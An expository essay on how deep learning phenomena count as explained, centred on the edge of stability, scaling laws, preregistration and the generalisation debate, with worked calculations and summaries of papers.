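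The lack of an explanation matters most when training methods change, and the law gives companies a reason to change them. With $b$ at 0.05 and a starting loss of 1, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71, so each increase lowers it by less than the one before. To make the loss fall faster, a company has to increase its compute faster than before or change how it trains.

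Researchers fit each law to one family of models, so a change of method doesn't refute the law, but it does show how little the law covers. A better method might lower $a$, so that the loss is a fixed percentage lower at every scale, or raise $b$, so that the advantage grows with compute. If $b$ goes from 0.05 to 0.06, the improvement is about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and 9% after a ten-thousandfold one. Researchers can't predict from the old runs which of these a new method will do. They could, at least in principle, if they had a theory that derived both numbers from the data and the training procedure.

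More generally, it is risky to treat a good predictor as an explanation. Del Giudice (2024) calls this the prediction-explanation fallacy and notes that scientists often make predictive models unrealistic on purpose to prevent overfitting. The penalty in ridge regression, for example, can improve predictions while making the individual coefficients less accurate. Preventing overfitting therefore makes a model's predictions on new data more reliable, but doesn't necessarily make the model a more accurate description of how the world works.

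### Writing the prediction down first

Anyone can describe a result as a prediction after seeing it. Douglas and Magnus mention that philosophers have compared lying about this to fabricating data. An honest researcher can also misremember what they expected. Varma and colleagues published their predictions and results together, so readers have to rely on their account of which came first.

Preregistration removes this problem by having researchers publish a dated description of the experiment and the expected result before they run it. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend it for work on deep learning phenomena, along with reporting negative results. It is especially useful in a field where experiments are easy to run. Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If a researcher quietly tries 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.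 Researchers can still try 20 tests if they preregister them, but readers can then see all 20.

Preregistration suits testing explanations better than finding phenomena. Researchers need to explore before they have anything to predict, and nobody could have preregistered the discovery of grokking. Inexpensive experiments also offer a partial substitute for preregistration. Once an explanation is public, other people can choose a new task, width or dataset and train the networks themselves. This tests the explanation fairly regardless of what its inventors knew.

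The written prediction should name a rival explanation that predicts a different result. For ungrokking, a plausible rival is that weight decay simply erodes whatever the remaining examples don't support. If so, stronger weight decay should make a network forget more. If circuit efficiency is the cause, the final test accuracy should stay the same however strong the weight decay is. Both explanations predict that test accuracy will fall, so showing this again wouldn't distinguish them, but varying weight decay can.

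The prediction should also state how large an error would count as failure. "The best learning rate will stay nearly constant" is consistent with almost any result. A researcher could instead test learning rates that differ by factors of two, and predict that the best one at a width of 4,096 will be at most one step away from the best at 256. The allowed difference has to be larger than the usual difference between random seeds, or chance will decide the outcome. If Varma and colleagues had said in advance how much the critical dataset size could differ between networks that start from scratch and networks that have already grokked, readers would know whether to count the twofold gap against the theory.

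## Applying all four standards to one case: training at the edge of stability

The edge of stability is one of the few deep learning phenomena that researchers have studied seriously under all four standards. It is a state of training in which gradient descent keeps improving a network even though the usual theory implies that training should break down. It concerns the sharpness of the training loss, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction the parameters can move, or equivalently the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If we picture the loss as a landscape, high sharpness means a valley with steep walls.

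In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example for every update. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed there or slightly above. From then on, the training loss often rose from one step to the next but kept falling over longer periods.

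### Two claims and a threshold

The explanandum consists of two claims, which need separate explanations:

- The rise: under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness of a network's training loss tends to increase as long as it is below $2/\eta$.
- The hovering: once the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, it stays close to that value, and the training loss keeps falling overall.

When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It often dips briefly at the start, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it typically drops again at the end.

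The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, a valley with curvature $\lambda$ and its lowest point at $x = 0$. The slope is $\lambda x$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x.$$

The error shrinks if $1 - \eta\lambda$ is between −1 and 1. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor falls below −1, so every step jumps across the valley and lands higher on the other side. With $\eta = 0.02$, the threshold is 100. Over 100 steps, the error shrinks to about an eighth of its size at a curvature of 99 and grows about sevenfold at 101.

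This explains where the number $2/\eta$ comes from, but it makes the hovering more puzzling, because training should diverge there. In one network trained with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness passed $2/\eta = 200$ and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew, and after about 215 steps the loss shot up, but then it fell again instead of diverging.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also tried momentum, which carries a fraction of each update over into the next. If that fraction is $\beta$, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ for Polyak momentum, and that value divided by $1+2\beta$ for Nesterov momentum. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the thresholds are 300 and 150, compared with 200 without momentum. In the experiments, the sharpness rose to the threshold for each method and levelled off. This is a severe test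 because the two kinds of momentum move the threshold in opposite directions.

### Toy models of the rise and the hovering

A model whose output is linear in its parameters can't show either effect under squared error, because its loss has the same curvature everywhere. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) therefore studies the next simplest kind, whose output is quadratic in its parameters. It proves for a two-dimensional case that a closely related measure of curvature rises towards a value slightly different from the edge. Larger quadratic models generally behaved similarly, though they had none of the structure of a neural network.

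*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent ends with the sharpness just below $2/\eta$. This matches the edge of stability more closely than many other simple problems do. On those, gradient descent can also avoid diverging at high sharpness, but it often ends well away from the threshold.

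An even simpler model appears in a later paper by Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. It has two parameters and the loss

$$\tfrac12\,y\,x^2 - \varepsilon y,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Think of $x$ as the position across a valley and $y$ as the position along it. The curvature across the valley is $y$, and the valley floor slopes down towards larger $y$, so going downhill leads to steeper walls. Gradient descent gives

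$$x \leftarrow (1-\eta y)\,x, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta\left(\varepsilon - \tfrac12x^2\right).$$

While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by $\eta\varepsilon$ at each step. After $y$ passes $2/\eta$, the swings in $x$ grow, and once $x^2$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$, $y$ falls. In real networks the cycles gradually die down, and Berthier adds two terms to the loss to reproduce this behaviour more faithfully.

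The hovering in this model is a real result, because $2/\eta$ does not appear in the loss. But the sharpness rises only because the model uses a valley chosen to have walls that get steeper downhill. The quadratic models are more informative about the rise, since they show it without such a choice.

### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same feedback operates for a large class of losses, including those of real networks. At a distance $x$ from the valley floor, the loss is higher by about $\tfrac12Sx^2$, where $S$ is the sharpness. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by making either $x$ or $S$ smaller. When $S$ is above the threshold, gradient descent overshoots in $x$, but each step also moves the parameters towards places where $S$ is lower. This effect gets stronger as the swings get wider. It comes from the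 third derivative of the loss, so it was absent from earlier analyses, which usually approximated the loss with only the first two.

Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two variables, the swing $x_t$ along the sharpest direction and the amount $y_t$ by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

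Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly going downhill raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the squared slope of the sharpness. This $\beta$ is not the momentum fraction. Suppose $\eta = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by 0.01 per step. At a swing of 0.02, it falls by 0.03 per step. It stays constant at a swing of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta} = 0.01$.

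If the system starts away from this balance, it cycles. The sharpness rises past the threshold, the swings grow, the sharpness falls below the threshold, and the swings shrink. The number of people on a footbridge would cycle in the same way if people kept arriving but left when it swayed too much. If the threshold were 100 people, the crowd would stay around 100 without anyone counting.

To test the equations, Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on labelled sentences. They calculated $\alpha$ and the strength of the feedback from the loss instead of fitting them to the observed swings. The predictions closely matched the measured loss and sharpness through the cycles, which died down towards the predicted balance. Some other experiments, especially with logistic loss, needed a more general version of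 the equations.

They also proved that the equations stay accurate for a limited stretch of training. The proof assumes that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising, that only one direction is unstable, and that the higher derivatives of the loss behave well. In real training, several directions usually become unstable one after another.

Mechanistic identification also requires an intervention. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had already performed one in 2021, when they cut the learning rate partway through training so that the threshold rose from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold. The feedback accounts for this, because the swings die away at the smaller learning rate and no longer hold the sharpness down.

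A more direct test would cancel the swings at every step while leaving the learning rate alone. If the feedback stops the sharpness from rising, the sharpness should then keep rising past $2/\eta$. Even a successful test would only identify the mechanism at the level of the loss landscape, because the equations don't specify which layers or neurons make a valley steep.

### Predicting the path with central flows

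With several unstable directions, the swings affect one another and become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to follow each swing and predicted the average path instead. Over time the swings to the left and right cancel, but their squares don't, so the average path still feels the push towards lower sharpness. With one unstable direction, the path follows

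$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],$$

where $w$ is the parameters and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared swing. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$, and it is $2\alpha/\beta$, the square of the swing at which Damian and colleagues' two effects balance. Below the threshold $\sigma^2$ is zero, and the equation becomes gradient flow, the standard smooth approximation to gradient descent. They call the full equation, which allows any number of unstable directions, a central flow.

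The flow also predicts the measured loss. The network is usually on the valley walls, so its average loss exceeds the loss on the floor by $\sigma^2/\eta$. In the example above, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0001 and the difference is 0.005.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested this on three kinds of image network, trained on part of CIFAR-10, and three kinds of sequence network, including a transformer, trained to sort. They used both squared error and cross-entropy loss. As well as the flow for gradient descent, they derived flows for RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and a simplified version of it.

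They started each flow and the real optimiser from the same parameters and compared them during training. In the plots, the predicted loss curves nearly coincide with the smoothed real ones, and the flow also predicts the size of the swings in each unstable direction. The flow generally stays close to the real parameters, while gradient flow drifts far from them. The paper gives no single figure for the flows' accuracy across all these runs.

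The flow has no constants to fit and doesn't use the real run after the start, so it would be hard to get this agreement by overfitting. But it is less accurate at large learning rates, after big spikes in the loss, and in networks with ReLUs. It is also often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. Simulating the flow takes so much computation that the tests were limited to small networks and datasets.

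The flows for the two RMSProp methods led to a less obvious prediction, that the push towards lower sharpness slows training at first but leads to flatter regions where larger steps are possible. These methods adjust their own step size, and at the edge the simplified one takes, on average, the largest stable step, $2/S$. When the researchers removed the push towards lower sharpness from the flow, training was faster early on and slower in the long run. They changed the equations rather than a real optimiser, but the complete flow had closely tracked the real one.

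However, a central flow doesn't predict the hovering itself. Cohen, Damian and colleagues saw that the sharpness stops at $2/\eta$ and chose $\sigma^2$ to make it stop there in the flow. Given that the sharpness stops there, the flow predicts the path, the loss and the size of the swings. Damian and colleagues explain why it stops through a feedback mechanism, which they worked out for one unstable direction.

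Berthier's paper supplies part of the missing derivation. It treats the loss as a steep valley plus a gentle slope of relative size $\varepsilon$, and separates three timescales. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the swings take about one step, the cycles about 100 and the movement along the valley about 10,000. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, gradient descent approaches the central flow, for any number of unstable directions. But Berthier describes the results as well-supported conjectures, not theorems. They still assume that the sharpness doesn't settle above $2/\eta$, which fails for some artificially constructed losses.

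Other 2026 papers propose flows that keep more detail. A central flow holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$, whereas in real training the sharpness first overshoots that value. *Edge Flow* (2026) lets the swings lag behind the sharpness, which reproduces the overshoot and the fading cycles after it. With several unstable directions, the real sharpness settles somewhat above $2/\eta$, and the sharpness in Edge Flow does too, but by a smaller amount. Both flows still matched the overall path of gradient descent on a convolutional network. *Rod Flow* (2026) reports a clearer difference on a loss with two parameters, where its flow tracked gradient descent precisely and the central flow took another path.

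Simon and colleagues group the edge of stability with scaling laws as simple empirical laws. But we know what keeps the sharpness hovering near its threshold, so that behavior is much better explained than the scaling laws are.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

All of this assumes that sharpness rises, without explaining why. Damian and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is positive, which means that moving down the loss gradient increases sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues say that the rise still has no theoretical explanation.

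Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. After they adjusted the learning rates for how much each optimiser amplifies its steps, the sharpness followed nearly the same curve for all ten until it came close to the edge. The curve differed between the three architectures they tried. So the rise depends on the network and its task, while the optimiser mainly determines where the rise stops. They also found that sharpness doesn't always rise overall, because at high learning rates the edge can lie below the starting sharpness, and training then has to bring it down.

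*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the rise in sharpness is larger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. Given a dataset and an architecture, a theory of the rise should be able to predict a specific value, such as the peak of 2,227.6 for the VGG. These trends only let us predict whether the value will be higher or lower than for another network.

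Theorists have derived the rise in sharpness in special cases. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) mentions a proof for two-layer linear networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny classifier with a learning rate of at least 0.9 and carefully chosen starting values. In that classifier, some examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss has the most curvature, and this raises the sharpness past $2/\eta$. That can't be the general reason, because sharpness also rises under squared error, whose curvature with respect to the network's output is constant.

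Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a more general approach and argues that gradient descent is forced towards $2/\eta$ from any starting point. The argument begins with an exact formula. If $E$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the steps so far, then the average curvature along the steps, with longer steps counting more, is

$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{2\,(L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{now}})}{E}.$$

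With $\eta = 0.02$ and a loss that has fallen from 1 to 0, this average is 80 when $E$ is 0.1 and 99 when $E$ is 2. The loss is bounded below, so if $E$ grows without bound, the average must approach 100.

The formula is correct, but $E$ doesn't have to keep growing. In a gentle valley the steps get shorter, $E$ levels off, and the curvature can stay low. This is possible in real networks. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained one to 99% accuracy with a learning rate so small that the sharpness never reached the threshold. Litman therefore shows that a run can't keep taking long steps without meeting curvature near $2/\eta$. It is still an open question why gradient descent on neural networks moves into steeper valleys instead of settling in a gentle one.

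### Verdicts for full-batch training

| Standard | The rise | The hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Toy reproduction | Passes, most convincingly in quadratic models | Passes |
| Analytic derivation | Passes only for a few very simple models | Passes with one unstable direction, under stated assumptions; not yet proved for several |
| Mechanistic identification | Fails: it depends on the network and task, but nobody has shown how | Mostly passes: the equations match real runs, but nobody has tested the feedback as directly as one could |
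| Prediction of new cases | Fails for its size; only the direction of some trends is predictable | Passes for the threshold with momentum, and for the path and swings in small networks |

"The edge of stability has been explained" is therefore a fair claim about the second column and a misleading one about the first.

### Small batches and generalisation

Engineers almost never train networks on the full batch. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues report that with small batches, the sharpness doesn't level off at $2/\eta$ or at any other fixed value. It still depends strongly on the settings, and larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. The full-batch pattern extends to large batches. When Lee and Lee trained on 4,096 images at a time, the sharpness at high learning rates was still inversely proportional to the learning rate.

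Small-batch training is harder to analyse because the batches are random. Each batch has its own loss landscape, so a step can be stable for one batch and unstable for the next. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that small-batch training needs its own measures of stability for this reason. Cohen, Damian and colleagues don't know whether small-batch training oscillates around a fixed path. If it doesn't, there is no path for a central flow to describe.

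Many people care about sharpness mainly because they hope flat valleys explain why networks generalise. If so, the hovering would help explain why large learning rates often work well, since a larger $\eta$ lowers the limit on sharpness. Damian and colleagues found in one standard setting that full-batch training generalised better at larger learning rates. This doesn't show that lower sharpness was the reason, because the learning rate affects the whole path through parameter space.

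The other evidence is mixed. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship unclear. It cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which sharpness-based measures correlated most strongly with generalisation, but notes that correlation doesn't establish causation. Theory supports a causal link in some simple models, including two-layer networks.

Sharpness can't determine test error by itself. The hundredfold rescaling that ruled out prime numbers as a cause of accuracy leaves a ReLU network's test error unchanged, but it makes the curvature with respect to the rescaled layer's outgoing weights 10,000 times larger. Sharpness could still matter among the networks that training reaches. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that sharpness at any single point may be the wrong thing to measure, because the parameters keep moving at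 the edge, and proposes measuring the whole region in which they move.

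## Which standard researchers use when they call a puzzle resolved

The edge of stability got a separate verdict under each standard, but researchers usually give a puzzle a single verdict, such as "explained" or "not understood", and rarely name the standard they used. We can often infer the standard from the evidence they cite and what they say is still missing.

The first step is to copy out the verdict and the exact behaviour it refers to. The next is to note the evidence for it, which could be a toy model, a derivation, a mechanism found in a trained network or a successful prediction. One verdict usually fits several standards, so the last step is to look for another behaviour with similar evidence but a different verdict.

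### Six verdicts from one paper

"There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning" is well suited to this, because Simon and colleagues judge many behaviours within a few pages:

| Behaviour | Verdict | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| The geometry of neural collapse | "explained" | A derivation from a standard loss and a little weight decay |
| Sharpness hovering near $2/\eta$ | "More is understood" | Equations whose predictions closely match real training |
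| The rise in sharpness | A quantitative explanation "remains to be found" | A proof for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions |
| The power law for test loss | "We still do not know" | Many candidate theories, none of which reliably predicts the exponent |
| The neural feature ansatz | "only partial theoretical explanations" | A formula that is often accurate but has no general derivation |
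| Learning rates that carry over to wider networks | Theory "does not fully account for" the success | A calculation for infinite width |

The neural feature ansatz is a formula for the first layer of a trained network. It implies that the layer's weights are largest in the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive on average over the data.

For Simon and colleagues, a proof in a simplified setting isn't enough (third row), and neither is an accurate formula (fourth and fifth rows). Neural collapse has been derived, and the result matches ordinary networks. The working standard therefore seems to be an analytic derivation whose result agrees with measurements on realistic networks.

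This standard is lenient in two ways. It allows explanations devised after the result was known, since researchers measured the geometry of neural collapse before anyone derived it. It also doesn't require a mechanism, since the usual derivation treats the features as free variables and leaves out the layers that produce them. The authors may have used "explained" loosely in a short passage. They also aren't neutral judges of everything in the table, because Jeremy Cohen, one of the fourteen authors, led two of the main studies of the edge of stability.

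Simon and colleagues use a weaker verb. They write that networks in the lazy regime "capture" double descent and scaling laws, but also that nobody knows where scaling laws come from. Capturing a behaviour in this sense means deriving it in an idealised model, without claiming that real networks show it for the same reason.

The same paper contains a stronger example of a successful explanation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If gradient descent takes extremely small steps, $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. With starting values of 3 and 1, it stays at 8 whatever the training data. Theorists first noticed this kind of pattern in linear networks. They later traced it to a symmetry in which doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. They then used other symmetries to find conserved quantities in networks with ReLUs and attention. The explanation therefore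 accounted for the original case and led to new ones.

One paper can't show how common each standard is across the field. Measuring that would require a random sample of papers that claim to explain something, with two people independently classifying the evidence in each. Existing criticism of the field's habits is less systematic. Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge that their judgement of the literature is "ultimately subjective".

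### Seven requirements for a theory

Simon and colleagues also list what they want from a mature theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. It should be:

- fundamental, starting from a basic description of training and eventually deriving any assumptions made along the way;
- mathematical, with unambiguous statements about quantities;
- predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements support;
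- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture;
- intuitive, favouring simple insight over technical complexity;
- useful, for example by reducing the trial and error in choosing training settings;
- humble, stating clearly where it stops applying.

These are goals for a whole science, so no single result should have to meet them all, but they help show how Simon and colleagues decide whether something is explained. They seem to care more about whether a result is fundamental than whether it is useful. The derivation of neural collapse is mathematical and intuitive, but it isn't comprehensive and has few uses. A scaling law is mathematical, predictive and very useful, but it isn't fundamental, and they regard its origin as unknown.

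A theory built to fit old measurements could count as "predictive" here, so the requirement is weaker than predicting new cases. Elsewhere the paper sets a stricter standard, calling the prediction of scaling exponents from first principles "a decisive test" of any theory of scaling laws.

None of the seven requires finding the parts of a trained network that produce a behaviour. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while they compare learning mechanics to physics. They also expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted settings, and accept this to keep the picture simple. Grokking on modular arithmetic could well be such a setting, so a theory might satisfy them without explaining grokking.

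### What happened to the puzzles of 2019

Comparing old lists of puzzles with new ones is another way to study which puzzles the field considers resolved. In 2019, the computer scientist Boaz Barak listed six in *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. In 2026, Simon and colleagues listed ten open directions.

| Puzzle in 2019 | Closest open direction in 2026 | What happened |
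|---|---|---|
| Why networks with more parameters than examples generalise | Whether training minimises some form of complexity | Still open, but narrower |
| Why gradient descent reaches a low loss at all | Why some optimisers work better than others | Partly dissolved, then replaced |
| Why networks often cope with data from a new source | None | Off the list, unanswered |
| Why tiny changes to an image fool networks | None | Off the list, unanswered |
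| What happens inside a network | How to define the features it learns | Still open, but more precise |
| What makes natural images and text learnable | What a theory of natural data would look like | Still open |

Barak dissolved most of the second puzzle in the post itself. The puzzle is that gradient descent comes close to the lowest point of a network's loss, even though finding that point is computationally intractable in general. But reaching the lowest point is not what makes a network good, since many low points generalise badly and many higher ones generalise well. Barak joked that the remaining puzzle is how stochastic gradient descent finds the parameters it finds.

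This doesn't completely dissolve the puzzle, because the joke doesn't explain why training loss falls almost to zero in huge networks. Simon and colleagues mention the usual answer, that having so many parameters makes the problem easy, but they say researchers still have to work out how this happens in neural networks.

The two puzzles no longer on the list are still unsolved. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that there is still no robust general way to tell when an input is too unlike the training data, and describes adversarial examples as easy to construct and difficult to characterise or prevent. Their absence is weak evidence that researchers have abandoned them, because Simon and colleagues chose directions that they expect a theory of training to settle within a decade, and Barak's list wasn't meant to be complete either.

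The same caution applies to other lists of open questions. In the slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, which cite work from 2025, Telgarsky asks how gradient descent learns features, what depth adds, and what language models can compute with and without written reasoning. Generalisation is missing only because Telgarsky excludes it at the start, along with safety and interpretability.

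*A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025) puts the topics that theorists know most about first. Generalisation comes fifth of seven, after the size of internal values, the choice of training settings, optimisation and feature learning. The chapter on generalisation was still unwritten.

The question is also much older than deep learning's success. In a comment on Barak's post, Mikhail Belkin quoted four questions the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995. The first was why neural networks with so many parameters don't overfit, and the third was why training doesn't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Belkin thought all four still seemed fresh 24 years later.

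Double descent and grokking have been studied a great deal, but Simon and colleagues mention neither in their ten directions of 2026. They give more space to regularities that appear in many networks, such as scaling laws and the similar representations that different models learn.

### Opposite verdicts on generalisation

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known statement of the generalisation puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of training images with random ones, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained standard networks on these images without changing any settings.

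The updated version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), reports results for a network with about 1.6 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. Without weight decay or randomly cropped images, the network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and 85.75% accuracy on the test set. It also reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was then 9.78%, about what guessing would give. A similar network for ImageNet fitted 95.2% of 1.2 million random labels.

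These results rule out the popular explanation that the network generalises well because it can represent only simple rules. Such a network would fail to fit random labels, which would show up as training error. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the remaining puzzle is that the learning algorithm generalises well without having a simple model class.

Zhang and colleagues argue that any proposed measure of generalisation must give different results for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, because only the first can generalise. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure, fails this test because it scores a whole family of models by how well the family can fit random labels, and the family is the same in both cases. In 2016 they concluded that nobody had found a precise measure by which these networks are simple, and in 2021 they kept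 the call to rethink generalisation in their title.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson answers that suitable theory had existed for decades. One such result says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $P(h)$ is a weight given to the trained network $h$ by a rule fixed before anyone sees the data. The rule can favour networks that compress to a small file. If the file has $C$ bits, $P(h)$ is roughly $2^{-C}$.

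With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, because no shorter file can hold that many random labels. The formula then gives a limit of 107 points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. Compressed size therefore passes Zhang and colleagues' test.

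It also gives useful results in practice. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Wilson's paper also includes toy reproductions. One fits a polynomial with powers up to $x^{150}$, using a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power. If the penalty doubles with each power, the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as the constant term. The polynomial uses low powers when the data are simple, but it can still fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

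The two sides largely agree on the facts. Zhang and colleagues asked for a precise measure by which large networks are simple, and Wilson supplies one, so on that question Wilson has the better case. But the formula only shows that a network will generalise if it fits the data and compresses well, not why training finds such a network. In the polynomial, the preference for simplicity comes from a penalty that Wilson added by hand.

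Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions. The suggested reason is that simple solutions take up far more of the parameter space than overfitted ones, so almost any search will find one. Wilson supports this with experiments in which Chiang and colleagues picked parameters at random until they got a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones. These experiments come close to intervening on the mechanism, and they suggest that gradient descent isn't essential for generalisation, at least where random guessing can reach a low training loss.

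Simon and colleagues, citing Wilson, accept a bias towards simple functions as an important principle, but they still ask how the bias arises in training. Wilson's verdict rests on a derivation and toy reproductions, whereas Simon and colleagues also need an answer to that question, which nobody has yet given.

### Whether an explanation has to be useful

Jeffares and van der Schaar also require an explanation to be useful beyond the original puzzle. Two explanations can be equally accurate, but only one may help people build better networks or understand other ones. They agree with Watson and colleagues that a theory without practical implications is "little more than a formal exercise".

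Jeffares and van der Schaar consider many explanations of double descent, grokking and lottery tickets too narrow by this standard. The lottery ticket hypothesis says that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. They think the evidence strongly supports it. But the original way to find the smaller network is to train the large one first, which defeats the purpose of saving computation. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis with Michael Carbin, said in 2023 that people shouldn't work on lottery tickets as a research area, although the work still held lessons for how to do science.

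To show how much attention these puzzles get, Jeffares and van der Schaar searched the papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024 for the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket". At least one of the phrases appeared in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. The counts include papers that mention a puzzle only in passing, so they measure how widely researchers know the puzzles rather than how many try to explain them.

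Jeffares and van der Schaar reply to three objections:

- Some research needs no purpose beyond curiosity. They agree that curiosity matters, but say most deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually.
- Researchers already know that the value of these puzzles lies in their wider implications. They reply that papers often don't show it, because many explain a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything else.
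- Nobody can know in advance which theories will be useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time.

The third objection is stronger than Jeffares and van der Schaar's reply suggests. They give several examples of useful work that came out of these puzzles. Research on grokking, for instance, led Prieto and colleagues to discover a numerical instability in softmax, a very common operation, and to develop a more stable version. This would have been hard to predict from a puzzle about modular arithmetic. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves observe that much of the practical value has been a by-product of the research.

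Usefulness is a sensible criterion for choosing what to work on, but a poor test of whether an explanation is correct, because a wrong theory can inspire a good method and a correct account of grokking may have no application. It is better to ask separately whether a puzzle has an explanation and whether it was worth explaining.

### Theorists, interpretability researchers and engineers

Mathematical theorists often consider a question settled once they have a theorem with the right conditions. Telgarsky asks for "necessary and sufficient conditions" on feature learning, and gives both a mathematical and an empirical reason for studying most of the technical problems. One solved problem is a task whose label depends on whether two particular inputs, out of many, have the same sign. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that a network with one hidden layer can learn this task from fewer examples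 than a lazy network needs. The proof doesn't cover the usual starting values or versions with three or more relevant inputs, and theorists can't yet analyze practical networks this way.

Simon and colleagues are theorists too, but they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous guarantees for the worst case. A physicist might accept the central flow as an explanation of the edge of stability because it matches experiments, even though it lacks the proof that a mathematician would wait for.

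Interpretability researchers look for mechanisms but disagree about how complete an account has to be. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases. The ambitious camp considers a circuit unfinished if it leaves some behaviour unexplained, while the pragmatic camp can stop once it can detect or change the behaviour it cares about. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved toward the pragmatic approach in 2025.

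Engineers can often improve a network without explaining why it works, by measuring its score, changing something and measuring again. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, calls careful testing and monitoring of a system's performance "operational rigor" and argues that in AI it takes the place of understanding. Larger models and more data have also improved performance so reliably that there is less pressure to find out why.

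Nguyen asks less of theorists than Simon and colleagues do, counting a theorem as explanatory insight if it makes a behaviour plausible. For example, loose guarantees from classical learning theory help to explain why networks generalise better with more data. In Craver's terms, such a theorem may offer only a how-possibly explanation. Nguyen also observes that successful results in AI usually come from exploration rather than confirming a prediction, and that researchers propose many explanations only after seeing the behaviour. If so, researchers apply the standard of predicting new cases least often.

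### What reviewers reward

Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. This preference favours long derivations over simple experiments that could show whether those derivations apply to real networks. It also conflicts with their requirement that a theory be intuitive.

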